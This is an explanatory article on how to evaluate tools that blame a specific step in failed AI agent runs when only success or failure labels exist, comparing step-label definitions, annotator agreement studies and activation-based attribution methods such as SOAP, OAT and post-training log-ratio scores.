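# How to check which step an interpretability tool blames when only outcomes are labelled

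## Why do outcome labels not show which step went wrong?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many turns. It calls a tool (a search engine, a code editor, an airline's booking system), reads the result and decides what to do next. When an agent fails, its developers want to know which step went wrong. Researchers now build tools that search the record of a failed attempt for that step, but these tools are hard to check because often all we know about the attempt is that it failed.

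### Runs, transcripts and labels

An *agent run* is one attempt at a task, made up of ordered *steps*, which are messages, tool calls and tool results. The *transcript* is the written record of the run, and the *outcome label* is a single mark of success or failure for the whole run. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the outcome from the agent's account of it. A flight-booking agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

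Outcomes are often easy to check by computer. For example, SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software bugs, and its grader runs the project's tests on the agent's fix. The fix passes only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks no others. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent eight times on each of 150 such tasks, which gave them 1,200 outcome labels without anyone having to read a transcript.

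Those runs averaged 61 steps. Someone normally has to read a failed run to give it a *step label*, which marks the step to blame. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts labelled 184 failures from systems in which several agents work together. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on it, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15 to 30% of their annotations. The work is slow partly because an annotator may have to retrace what the agent did. If an agent browsed the web and came back without the answer, the annotator has to visit the same sites to learn whether the information was missing or the agent overlooked it.

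Other hand-labelled collections are about the same size. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark on when an agent failure can be caught, lists sets of 170, 200 and 204 runs as well as the set of 184 runs. It also lists a collection of 12,326 runs, which has step labels only because its makers inserted the errors themselves.

Outcome labels are plentiful and step labels are scarce, so it would be useful to infer the second from the first. Many of the tools that try this use an *attribution score*, a number for each part of an input that represents that part's share in a result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the general case. A model f takes an input x with d features and returns a prediction f(x). An attribution method then returns d numbers, φ₁ to φ_d, which divide the credit or blame for that prediction among the features. In an image the features are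 pixels. In an agent run they can be steps, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) computes one score per step and picks the step with the highest. In Sarpong and Commey's definition, the scores divide up a model's prediction, which is different from the failure itself, and much of the difficulty comes from that difference.

### Ducks, molecules and agent runs

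Computer vision researchers faced the problem years earlier. Suppose every photograph in a collection is labelled "duck" or "no duck", but nobody has drawn a box around any duck. *Weakly supervised localization* means learning to locate the ducks from those labels alone. A common method is to train a classifier on the labels, compute an attribution score for every pixel, overlay the scores on the picture as a *saliency map*, and keep the pixels that score above some threshold.

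The classifier only has to predict the right label for the whole image. Ducks tend to sit on water, and Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* that photographs of ducks contain far more lake than feet, so even exact knowledge of how strongly each patch is associated with the label "duck" can rank the water above the feet.

*Multiple instance learning* is the general form of the task. The learner receives labelled *bags* of *instances*, but the instances themselves have no labels. *Multiple Instance Learning* (Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, 2016) gives drug discovery as one example. A molecule can take many shapes, and perhaps only one produces the desired effect. The laboratory can observe whether the molecule works but not which shape is responsible. The molecule is the bag and its shapes are the instances. Under the *standard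 assumption*, a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive, and negative otherwise. With 1 for positive and 0 for negative, the bag's label is Y = max(y₁, …, y_N).

Choe and colleagues treat an image as a bag of patches. A failed run fits the same mould:

| Whole example | Label on the whole | Parts | Missing label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | duck or no duck | pixels or patches | which pixels are duck |
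| Molecule (bag) | works or does not | shapes (instances) | which shape works |
| Agent run | failure or success | steps | which step is to blame |

Failure takes the place of the positive label here, since the faulty step is the thing to find.

The standard assumption of multiple instance learning does not always fit agent runs. Taken literally, it implies that a successful run contains no faulty step, yet agents make mistakes and recover from them. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), who apply multiple instance learning to step-by-step mathematical reasoning in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, concede that language models sometimes reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. A failed run may also have no single bad step. Carbonneau and colleagues give traffic jams as an example where no single instance determines the label, because one car does not make a jam. Some agent failures are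 like that, and in others the agent gives up. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) searched 596 failed customer-service runs for an action that made the goal unreachable, and could confirm such an action in only 66 of them.

A run also differs in kind from a photograph because each step responds to the ones before it. One mistake therefore leaves traces throughout the rest of the transcript.

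### Two scorers that fit every label

A small invented case shows what those traces do. An agent moves airline passengers to new flights, and every run has five steps:

1. The agent reads the passenger's request.
2. It looks up the passenger's booking.
3. It calls the rebooking tool, with the booking number as the argument.
4. The tool replies.
5. The agent writes a closing message.

Of 100 agent runs, 40 failed. In each failed run, the agent entered a wrong booking number at step 3, and the tool replied with an error message at step 4. In each of the 60 successful runs, the agent entered the right number and the tool replied with a confirmation.

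Let a = 1 if the argument at step 3 is wrong, e = 1 if the reply at step 4 is an error message, and y = 1 if the run failed; otherwise each is 0. In all 100 runs, a = e = y.

Scorer A predicts failure whenever a = 1 and assigns all the blame to step 3. Scorer B predicts failure whenever e = 1 and assigns all the blame to step 4. Their predictions are identical and correct on all 100 runs, so any measure calculated from predictions and outcome labels (such as accuracy, training loss, or how well the failures rank above the successes) is the same for both. For any weight w between 0 and 1, a scorer that predicts wa + (1 − w)e also matches y on every run, and it assigns a share w of the blame to step 3 and the rest to step 4.

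More data of the same kind, even 100,000 runs, would not break the tie between A and B as long as the wrong number and the error message always occur together.

Anyone who reads the transcripts can see that step 3 needs fixing, but seeing this takes knowledge of how a booking tool works, which the labels don't contain. Separating the scorers requires a run in which only one of a and e occurs. For example, the wrong number might belong to another passenger, so the tool accepts it and the run fails with no error message. B misses that failure. If no such run turns up, someone can make one by editing a step. Correcting the number at step 3 and letting the agent continue gets the passenger the new flight, whereas replacing the error message at step 4 with a confirmation leaves the passenger on the old one. The *decisive step* is usually defined as the earliest step whose correction alone would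 have turned the failure into a success. By that definition it is step 3, although a more alert agent would have read the error and tried again. Researchers do not all define the blamed step in the same way.

Real transcripts contain the same pattern, which Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call *downstream contamination*. A plausible but wrong tool argument sets off a string of visible errors and retries, and a scorer that rates each step separately picks the final retry. In one run from Zhang and colleagues' collection, a wrong click at step 12 takes the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent uses up later steps trying to recover.

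Many ways of scoring steps can fit the same outcome labels, and a scorer trained on those labels can learn one that doesn't locate the error. Jia and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to give an error probability to each *prefix* of a mathematical solution, which is the text up to and including a given step. The labels recorded only whether the final answers were right, and the highest prefix score served as the prediction for the whole solution. This training rule applies the standard assumption directly. On 1,024 wrong solutions, the average score stayed near zero at the early positions and then rose sharply at the last step. The final prefix contains the entire solution, so a high score there is enough to fit the label, and training doesn't push the model to raise the score earlier, where the first error is. The model got better at locating first errors for a while during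 training, but this ability then collapsed. The study used mathematical solutions rather than agent runs, but an agent's steps build on one another in the same way.

### What the model used, and what made the run fail

Suppose we run an interpretability tool on scorer B and it reports step 4. Whether that is a mistake depends on what we were using the tool to find.

The report correctly describes scorer B, which relies only on the error message. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines this kind of correctness, called *faithfulness*, as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour on a particular input. Faithfulness therefore doesn't depend on what happened to the passenger or in the booking system. The same report is false as an explanation of why the passenger has the wrong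 flight. Conversely, a tool that examined B and reported step 3 would identify the cause of the wrong flight but misdescribe B.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to separate faithfulness from the other things they might want from an explanation. Faithfulness is sometimes the right goal. For example, a US lender that rejects an application must give the applicant its principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that those reasons have to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision. But someone repairing an agent wants to know what happened in the run.

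Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) describe a related choice in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* and find that the better option differs between a credit-risk problem and a biological one. But even an explanation that is true to the data may not identify the cause. In the rebooking example, the data support blaming step 3 as much as step 4. Sarpong and Commey point out more generally that most attribution methods compute associations, which can be interpreted as causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

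A model can predict perfectly without having learned the real cause, as Scorer B does, so a faithful account of the model may not explain the failure. *AttributionLab* (2023), a test bed for attribution methods, likewise warns that a model with 100% accuracy on a dataset may not have learned the process that produced the labels.

With agents, the examined model need not be the agent itself. Many agents run on proprietary models whose internals outsiders cannot see, so Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues run the transcript through a separate open model and compute the scores from its internal states. A faithful account of how that model processes the text may reveal little about the agent that wrote it.

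### Five kinds of check

Researchers have tried several ways around the missing step labels. The most direct is to obtain a few location labels and hold them out, as Choe and colleagues do with a small set of fully labelled images that does not overlap with the test set. Deletion tests remove the highest-scoring parts, or keep only those parts, and measure how far the model's prediction moves, which bears on faithfulness. Controls show how well a method can appear to do without evidence. One compares the method with a rule that always names the last step, and another mixes in successful runs as decoys to see whether the method blames a step in them. Researchers can also plant errors or features at known places, which gives them a right answer to compare with. Because an agent can be rerun, Shen and colleagues restart theirs from successive points of a failed run and count how often it still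 succeeds, using an average of 331 restarts for each run they examine.

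## Which step counts as the right answer?

Researchers have to decide what a step label means before they can compare a tool's answer with it. They use at least four definitions, which can give different steps for the same run.

### Four definitions applied to one run

Take another invented run by the airline agent. A passenger with a Wednesday ticket wants to fly on Friday instead. Her fare permits a single change, which nobody can undo. The run has six steps, and each tool reply counts as part of the step that called the tool:

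1. The agent reads the request and notes that the passenger belongs to the airline's loyalty scheme. She doesn't, but nothing later depends on it.
2. It looks up her booking and reads it correctly.
3. It searches for flights on Saturday instead of Friday.
4. It picks a flight from the results and writes that the flight leaves on Friday, although the results say Saturday.
5. It calls the rebooking tool, which moves her to the Saturday flight and uses up her one change.
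6. It tells her that she is flying on Friday.

Zhang and colleagues label the decisive step in each run of Who&When, their collection of 184 failures. A step is decisive if replacing its action with a correct one, while keeping everything before it, would make the run succeed. If several steps qualify, they label the earliest. In the flight example, correcting the note about the loyalty scheme leaves the Saturday search in place, so the run still fails. Correcting the search at step 3 brings up Friday flights and the agent books one, so step 3 gets the label.

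The right answer depends on what may change after a step is corrected. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions "are adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If this means later actions change only in response to the correction, the answer is step 3. If an annotator may also repair every later mistake, correcting the harmless note at step 1 also leads to success, so the decisive step is the first mistake of any kind.

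*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead labels the point of no return. In its collection, TraceElephant, the blamed step t* is the first step after which every possible continuation fails. The agent could still notice the date after steps 3 and 4, but after step 5 it can no longer prevent the failure, so the right answer is step 5. Every failed run has a point of no return, even if it is only the last step, but some failed runs have no decisive step.

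TraceElephant's annotators also consider who was responsible for catching an error. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to verify facts, lets it through, they blame the second agent's step. If step 4 had been a verifier's check, annotators following this guidance would blame step 4. The formula would still give step 5, because the agent making the booking could have checked the date again.

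A third approach, used by Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, is to label every contributing error instead of a single step. A step qualifies if it contains an invented fact, a wrong tool call or a tool error that the agent failed to handle, and if that error goes uncorrected and contributes to the failure. In this run, steps 3, 4 and 5 qualify. The note at step 1 is false but doesn't contribute to the failure, and the message at step 6 comes after the errors that caused it. Yeh and colleagues dropped the requirement that fixing one step alone would make the run succeed because, they argue, failures often come from several errors compounding, and annotators can neither obtain a perfect replacement action nor regenerate the run from it.

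A simpler option for written reasoning is to mark the first step that commits to a false claim about the problem, the relevant science or the solution's own earlier reasoning, as Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) do in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. Trying an approach and abandoning it doesn't count as an error unless the solution asserts something false along the way. In the airline run the answer is step 1. Yeadon and colleagues chose this definition so that annotators don't also have to judge which error mattered most to the outcome, which they do less reliably.

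| Definition | What the annotator looks for | Answer in this run |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive step | earliest single correction that leads to success | 3 |
| Point of no return | earliest step after which nothing can save the run | 5 |
| Contributing errors | every uncorrected error that helped cause the failure | 3, 4 and 5 |
| First false claim | earliest false statement | 1 |

The best definition depends on the purpose. A developer repairing the agent's handling of dates needs to find step 3, while one deciding where to require human confirmation needs to find step 5. A tool that identifies step 3 would therefore be scored as correct against one set of labels and wrong against another.

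### How researchers built the labelled collections

The failures in Who&When come from two kinds of system. In 126 runs, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a new team of agents for each question. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files, and write and run code. The questions come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two sets of practical research tasks for AI assistants. CaptainAgent's runs have 5 to 10 steps, while Magentic-One's have 5 to 130.

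The three annotators split the transcripts equally. For each transcript, the annotator named an agent, a step and a reason, and noted any doubt. They then discussed the doubtful cases until they all agreed, and finally each reviewed some of another's labels. On the doubtful cases, initial disagreement ranged from 9 to 50% depending on who was reviewing whom. Because only one person first labelled each transcript, there is no figure for how often two people would independently choose the same step across all 184 transcripts.

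The annotators' written guidance also differs from the formal definition. As *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) restates it, annotators should choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, then choose that agent's first mistake. Suppose a search agent had taken step 3 of the airline run and a booking agent had taken steps 4 and 5. An annotator who considers the irreversible booking the more serious mistake would choose the booking agent and label step 4, even though the decisive step is still step 3.

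Zhang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could recover the labels. Their best method for identifying the agent averaged 53.5% accuracy, and their best method for identifying the step averaged 14.2%. These averages give equal weight to the two kinds of system, and to prompts with and without the correct answer to the original question. Choosing a step at random scores 19.1% on the CaptainAgent runs and 4.2% on the much longer Magentic-One runs, an average of 11.6%, which is only 2.6 points below the best method.

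The original scores partly measured how well the model could count steps. When Ma and colleagues repeated the test with the whole transcript in one prompt, GPT-4o named a step number beyond the end of the run in 14% of the Magentic-One runs and 21% of the CaptainAgent runs. Printing a number beside each step raised accuracy from 6% to 21% on Magentic-One and from 15% to 40% on CaptainAgent.

TraceElephant addresses another weakness of Who&When, which records what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it was given. By Chen and colleagues' count, this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the 184 failures. For TraceElephant they recorded the inputs, agent settings and tool logs of 380 new runs, of which 220 failed: 85 from CaptainAgent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-agent, which repairs software. Their main tool found 30% of the labelled steps with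 the full record, and 17% when they withheld the inputs and settings.

### How often annotators agree

Yeadon and colleagues measured agreement on the first false claim, which should be the easiest of the four definitions to apply. Six annotators watched a training video with worked examples and then independently marked 18 physics solutions written by language models. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 85.9% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They agreed on the exact step only 43.4% of the time, or 64.3% when a difference of one step counted as agreement.

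In the main study, physicists annotated 174 solutions, and two language models separately debated the same solutions. When the physicists and the models both named a step, they chose the same one in 51.4% of cases, compared with 15.1% expected by chance.

Agreement was much higher in Wang, Xie and Huo (2026), in *TrajAudit*. Two annotators independently marked the earliest decisive error in 102 failed runs of coding agents and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.78. Kappa corrects for lucky matches:

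κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Putting Yeadon and colleagues' 51.4% and 15.1% into the same formula gives about 0.43, so the gap between the two studies does not come from the choice of statistic. TraceElephant falls between them. Its annotators reached 0.64 for steps and 0.72 for agents on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that works with more than two people. However, TraceElephant describes the first round as dividing the runs among the annotators, so it is unclear how many runs those figures cover.

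*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined how experts judge steps without a shared standard. Three hired experts independently judged every step in 289 runs from CaptainAgent and Magentic-One, and could mark as many steps as they liked. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. So when one expert marked a step, any given colleague had also marked it about 48% of the time.

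In and colleagues conclude that a failure usually has several reasonable explanations and that looking for the one right step is a mistake. Their experiment can't quite establish this, because people who receive no definition may be answering different questions, and an annotator with a low threshold for calling something an error will mark many steps that nobody else does. The result does show that expertise without an agreed definition doesn't lead people to the same step.

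### Rereading the Who&When labels

Ma and colleagues reread 29 of the Magentic-One runs to check labels that a panel had already settled, and considered the label uncertain in 14. Nine of these 14 runs contained several separate attempts at the task, each with its own possible error. In five, two agents shared the fault. In seven, they could see no clear error at the labelled step. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

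The problems combine in one run where the system had to find a particular astronomy picture in an online archive and tried four times. The label marks step 32, during the first attempt, as the mistake because the browsing agent did not scroll to the bottom of the page as instructed. On the second attempt, the system switched to a calendar. The orchestrator told the browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated. Correcting the first attempt might have made the second unnecessary, but a better second attempt might also have found the picture.

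A larger rereading had similar results, although a language model did the reading. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 88 Who&When runs without using the human labels. Claude looked for the origin of the failure, meaning the earliest fault whose consequences reached the end of the run. It chose the same step as the human label in 40 runs, an earlier step in 37 and a later step in 11.

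An origin earlier than the labelled step doesn't necessarily contradict the label, because a false assumption can enter the plan at one step and do its damage at a later one, where a correction would still have saved the run. The 11 answers that name a step after the labelled one are more troubling. In most of these cases, the agents later repaired the labelled error, and a different error remained at the end. The study did not measure how closely human annotators using the same instructions would agree with Claude.

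Its other finding came from a text search and needed no judgement. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the orchestrator and stopped the system. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human labellers blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25. An earlier mistake may have caused some of these runs to fail anyway, but we can't tell from the transcripts how they would have ended if the filter hadn't stopped them.

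### Why the agreement figures differ

The coding study began with 500 candidate runs and kept 102. It removed unclear tasks and unfair tests, then every run with more than one failing test, because several failures might have several causes. It also excluded systems with more than one agent. The kappa of 0.78 therefore measures agreement on the fifth of the runs most likely to have a single answer.

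Its two annotators had helped write the guideline they followed, which told them to mark an error only once the agent had settled on a flawed direction, not while it was still weighing possibilities. The largest source of disagreement in Yeadon and colleagues' pilot was how to treat such exploration, and they settled their rule only after the pilot. The experts used by In and colleagues had no common rule.

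Within a single collection, agreement is lower on longer runs. Claude's answer was within one step of the human label in 66% of the short CaptainAgent runs and 45% of the longer Magentic-One runs. But the coding runs average about 50 steps and have the highest agreement, so people can agree on long transcripts when the task and the rule are clear.

The figures of 0.434, 0.64 and 0.78 all come from before the annotators discussed individual cases. TraceElephant's final labels are unanimous because discussion continued until everyone agreed, so the unanimity does not show whether three other people would have settled on the same step.

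### The highest score a tool can show

People disagree less about the right answer when they label images. Two people drawing a box around a duck will rarely differ on which object is the duck, though they may differ on whether to include the tip of its tail. The usual scoring rule allows for such small differences by accepting any box that overlaps the reference box enough.

The equivalent for agent runs seems to be accepting nearby steps, which Zhang and colleagues tried on the Magentic-One runs. They gave GPT-4o the whole transcript, and its answer fell within one step of the label in 12% of runs and within five steps in 43%. But neighbouring steps can need different repairs. In the airline run, step 4 is a misreading and step 5 is an irreversible purchase. A margin of five steps would also accept almost any answer in a ten-step run.

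Disagreement also limits the score that even an ideal tool could reach. Suppose that a share pᵢ of qualified annotators would label step i of a certain run. Two annotators chosen at random agree with probability A = Σpᵢ². If one annotator's label serves as the answer, a tool does best by naming the most popular step, and it is then correct with probability M = max pᵢ. These two quantities are related:

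A ≤ M ≤ √A

The lower bound holds because A is a weighted average of the shares, so it can't exceed the largest share. The upper bound holds because M² is one of the terms that add up to A. For example, if 60% of annotators would choose step 3 and 40% would choose step 5, then A is 0.52 and the best possible tool scores 60%. The same bounds apply to averages over many runs.

Exact-step agreement in the pilot was 0.434, so the best achievable score is between 43% and 66%. For the coding runs it is at least 78%, since raw agreement can't be lower than kappa. These limits apply to labels from one annotator. Labels that a panel has discussed should be more stable, though Ma and colleagues' rereading suggests that many remain open to dispute. A tool that matched all 15 labels they accepted and half of the 14 they doubted would score 76%, and it would be unclear whether its seven misses were errors.

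In and colleagues go further and attribute the poor results on Who&When to the assumption of a single right answer, rather than to any weakness in the models. Ma and colleagues' figures support only part of this. GPT-4o found 24% of the uncertain labels and 44% of the labels the reviewers accepted, while the newer GPT-5 found 7% and 53%. Both models did worse on the uncertain labels, but those runs also tend to be longer and to contain more attempts, which would make them harder anyway. GPT-5 also missed 15 of the accepted labels, nearly half, and five of those 15 mark the step where the content filter stopped the system.

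## How do current tools choose a step without step labels?

Step labels are scarce and often disputed, so tools that don't need them are attractive. Several tools from 2026 look for the faulty step in a language model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. For every token (a word or part of a word), each layer of the model produces a vector, or list of numbers, that represents the token in the context of the preceding text. Most of these tools reduce the vectors to one per step, score that vector, and blame the step with the highest score. They differ mainly in what they compare each step with.

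### Comparing a step with other failed runs

SOAP, built by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, starts from failed runs. An open model such as Qwen3.5-9B reads the task and the run up to step t. SOAP then averages the model's vectors for step t's tokens at one layer to get vₜ, a vector of 4,096 numbers.

SOAP does this for every step in a reference set, which for the CaptainAgent part of Who&When holds about 38 failed runs. It stacks the vectors as the rows of a matrix R and applies a singular value decomposition:

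R = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular directions, ordered by how far the step vectors extend along them overall. The early directions therefore tend to capture what most steps share, such as message format and common ways of using tools. SOAP computes the first 20 directions and keeps a band C of neighbouring ones, which Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues choose using some labelled runs.

For a new step, SOAP measures how far its vector extends along each direction in the band, squares these lengths, averages them and inverts the result:

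q(vₜ) = (1/|C|) Σ ⟨vₜ, V_c⟩², summed over the directions c in C

S(t) = 1 / (q(vₜ) + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the band has two directions. A step that extends 3 and 4 units along them has q = 12.5 and a score of 0.08. A step that extends 1 and 2 units has q = 2.5 and a score of 0.4. The second step gets more blame because it has less of what the steps in R have in common.

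This works only if sound steps dominate R. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues say they do, because failure-related steps make up a small fraction of each run. But they also count later steps affected by the mistake as failure-related, and in their data the average mistake comes at about step 4 of 9 in the CaptainAgent runs and step 16 of 52 in the Magentic-One runs. More than half of an average run comes after the mistake, so R may contain many affected steps.

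SOAP also makes little use of the outcome label, since it never compares failures with successes. When its developers built the reference set R from new runs that mixed the two, accuracy on the CaptainAgent runs was 46.56%, compared with 47.62% for failures alone. They also built R from runs on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use. Accuracy on the CaptainAgent runs was then 42.86% with 50 failures and 38.10% with 50 successes, but on the Magentic-One runs it was 28.74% with either set.

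### Passing later evidence back to earlier steps

Scoring each step on its own is subject to downstream contamination, because the steps after a mistake can look worse than the mistake itself.

SOAP's remedy uses *attention*. As a language model processes a token, it gives every earlier token a weight, which determines how much information it draws from there. SOAP adds up the weights that run from the tokens of step t to the tokens of an earlier step i, averages them over several layers, and rescales them so that the weights leading back from step t sum to 1. Calling the rescaled weight w(i,t), it then computes:

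B(i) = Σ w(i,t) S(t) / Σ w(i,t), summed over all later steps t

S̃(i) = S(i) + γB(i)

B(i) is the average score of the later steps that draw on step i, with more weight on those that draw on it heavily. The setting γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of this average to add to step i's own score. Because B(i) is an average rather than a sum, an early step doesn't score higher just by having many later steps draw on it. No steps follow the last one, so its score doesn't change.

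In one CaptainAgent run, the agents had to find out which command someone clicks in a video on a coding blog. One agent submitted code that loops over an empty search result, and the next step reported the crash. In thousandths, the code scored 17.44 and the crash report 21.64, so the base score blamed the crash report. For these runs γ is 0.6, and each step passes its score only to the earlier step it attends to most. The crash report's score goes back to the code, which rises to 17.44 + 0.6 × 21.64 = 30.42. The crash report receives nothing, and SOAP correctly blames the code. A later message asking the group to open a link came close, rising to 28.63 because the message after it also had a high score.

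A second example, from a Magentic-One run of 73 steps, is less convincing. The system had to find the cheapest way to mail a DVD to Colombia. At step 8 the browsing agent, told to look up DHL's prices, clicked on a FedEx page instead. The run ended with a page of search results and no price. The base score was 2.65 for the last step and 2.59 for the FedEx click. Rescoring raised the click to 2.74 and left the last step unchanged. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues attribute this gain to the later steps that attended to the click. However, many other steps gained about as much as the click's 0.15, and the last step couldn't gain anything. Adding 0.15 to every step except the last would have picked the same step.

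The overall results show a similar difference between short and long runs. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested on half of each collection (63 CaptainAgent runs and 29 Magentic-One runs) and averaged over three random splits. With Qwen3.5-9B, rescoring raised accuracy on the CaptainAgent runs from 39.15% to 47.62%, or 16 more correct answers in 189 tests. On the longer Magentic-One runs, it raised accuracy from 33.33% to 34.48%, or one more correct answer in 87. The correction may help less on long runs, even though they leave more room for contamination, because the reading model can process at most 8,192 tokens at a time. SOAP drops the oldest steps to stay within that limit, so late steps can't attend to them.

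SOAP nevertheless takes under a second per run on one graphics processor, and it compares well with prompting. ErrorProbe, which puts a series of questions to a language model, scored 49.21% on the CaptainAgent runs and 16.09% on the Magentic-One runs with GPT-5. On TraceElephant, SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B found the labelled step in 35.66% of 43 CaptainAgent test runs and 23.19% of 46 Magentic-One test runs.

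### Learning how successful runs move

Yeh and colleagues trained their tool, OAT, on fewer than 100 successful MCP-Atlas runs. OAT learns how activations change from step to step in these runs and gives high scores to steps that depart from that pattern.

Qwen3.5-27B supplies a vector for each step, which OAT compresses to 64 numbers. OAT places the steps at equal intervals on a timeline from 0 to 1 and draws a smooth curve X through their vectors. A small neural network f then controls a hidden state z:

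z(u) = z(0) + ∫₀ᵘ f(v, z(v)) dX(v)

The state z starts from the task description and changes as the curve moves, and f determines how strongly it responds to each movement. A further linear step converts z into a predicted vector ĥₜ for each step. Training adjusts the network so that ĥₜ comes as close as possible to the actual vector hₜ in successful runs. In a failed run, the score is the squared distance between the two:

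eₜ = ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖²

Here, "predicted" means that the network reconstructs the run rather than forecasting it, because the curve X passes through every step, including the one that OAT is scoring. Yeh and colleagues also tried a version that uses only the starting point, but it performed worse. That version would assign a single route to each task, although many routes can succeed.

OAT learns what is typical of successful runs, which may differ from what is correct. It may flag a step where the agent recovers from a difficulty in an unusual way, and miss a wrong booking number that moves the activations just as a right one would. Yeh and colleagues labelled every contributing error in 88 failed MCP-Atlas runs. OAT's three highest-scoring steps included at least one of these errors in 77.7% of runs. A standard outlier detector that ignores the order of steps reached 78.4%, so modelling how the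 activations move from step to step didn't improve this measure. OAT ranked steps slightly better overall, placing a step labelled as an error above an unlabelled one 63% of the time, against 59% for the detector.

OAT's top three steps included the labelled step in 45.1% of the 184 failures in Who&When. Its accuracy is much lower when it has to name one step. Using Qwen3.5-9B, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues measured 16.72% on their 63 CaptainAgent runs and 10.11% on their 29 Magentic-One runs. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 9.68% on 124 CaptainAgent runs and 5.17% on all 58 Magentic-One runs.

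These low figures probably don't come from a poor reconstruction of the tool. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues counted the top three steps, OAT found the labelled one in 56.72% of runs in one part and 25.75% in the other. Weighted by the size of the parts, that is about 47%, close to what Yeh and colleagues reported. OAT often ranks the labelled step near the top but seldom first. Its developers' case studies suggest that downstream contamination is again the reason, because when OAT missed the original error, it still gave high scores to the steps where the failure became explicit in the text.

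The comparison with SOAP is uneven because OAT learned only from MCP-Atlas, while SOAP's reference runs came from the same collection as its test runs. When SOAP instead used successful MCP-Atlas runs as its reference, it scored 38.10% and 28.74%, so the difference in data explains only part of the gap.

### Comparing a model before and after training

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) computes a score from two versions of the same model. Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to the version it started from, called the reference. If training has made a piece of text less likely, that text presumably tended to lead to lower rewards.

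The mathematics makes this precise. Let s be the text so far and a the next token. Let Q(s,a) be the expected future reward after choosing a, less any penalties still to come, and let β be the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this arrangement gives each token the probability

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp((Q(s,a) − V(s)) / β)

V(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it serves as an average value of continuing from s. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

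β log(π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the *advantage* of a token, or how much better the token is than the average choice at that point. The left-hand side contains only two probabilities and a constant, so anyone who has both models can calculate it without seeing a reward. For example, if training cuts a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.02, the log ratio is log 0.2, or about −1.6. Oh and colleagues combine the token scores within each step and blame the step with the lowest combined score.

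The second model matters because correct text can also be improbable. A language model assigns tool calls a low probability partly because they don't resemble ordinary prose, and dividing by the reference model's probability removes much of that effect. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used a single model and blamed the step with the least probable text, they scored 3.70% on the CaptainAgent runs and 8.05% on the Magentic-One runs.

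The equation holds exactly only for a perfectly trained model and its true reference. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside a company can easily test how close a public model comes to this ideal. Companies also rarely release the reference, so the usual substitute is the *base model*, a version from before the later stages of training. To measure the effect of this substitution, they trained a small model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and had it make 128 attempts from each of 64 starting positions. The score picked out a successful attempt every time with the true reference, but beat a random choice by only 4.1 points with the base model. This experiment tested the choice between whole attempts, which is easier than finding a step within one.

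On Who&When, the score's use also departs from its theory, because GPT-4o produced the runs but the two probabilities come from other models. The ratio therefore reflects how training changed a model that never did the task. Oh and colleagues tested the score on all 184 failures and describe it as rivalling AgenTracer on the Magentic-One part. AgenTracer is a model trained on about 2,500 failures with step labels, and Jin and colleagues list its accuracy on that part as 20.68%, or 12 runs out of 58. Matching AgenTracer without step labels is a real achievement, but that accuracy is still low.

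### Raw activations look much alike

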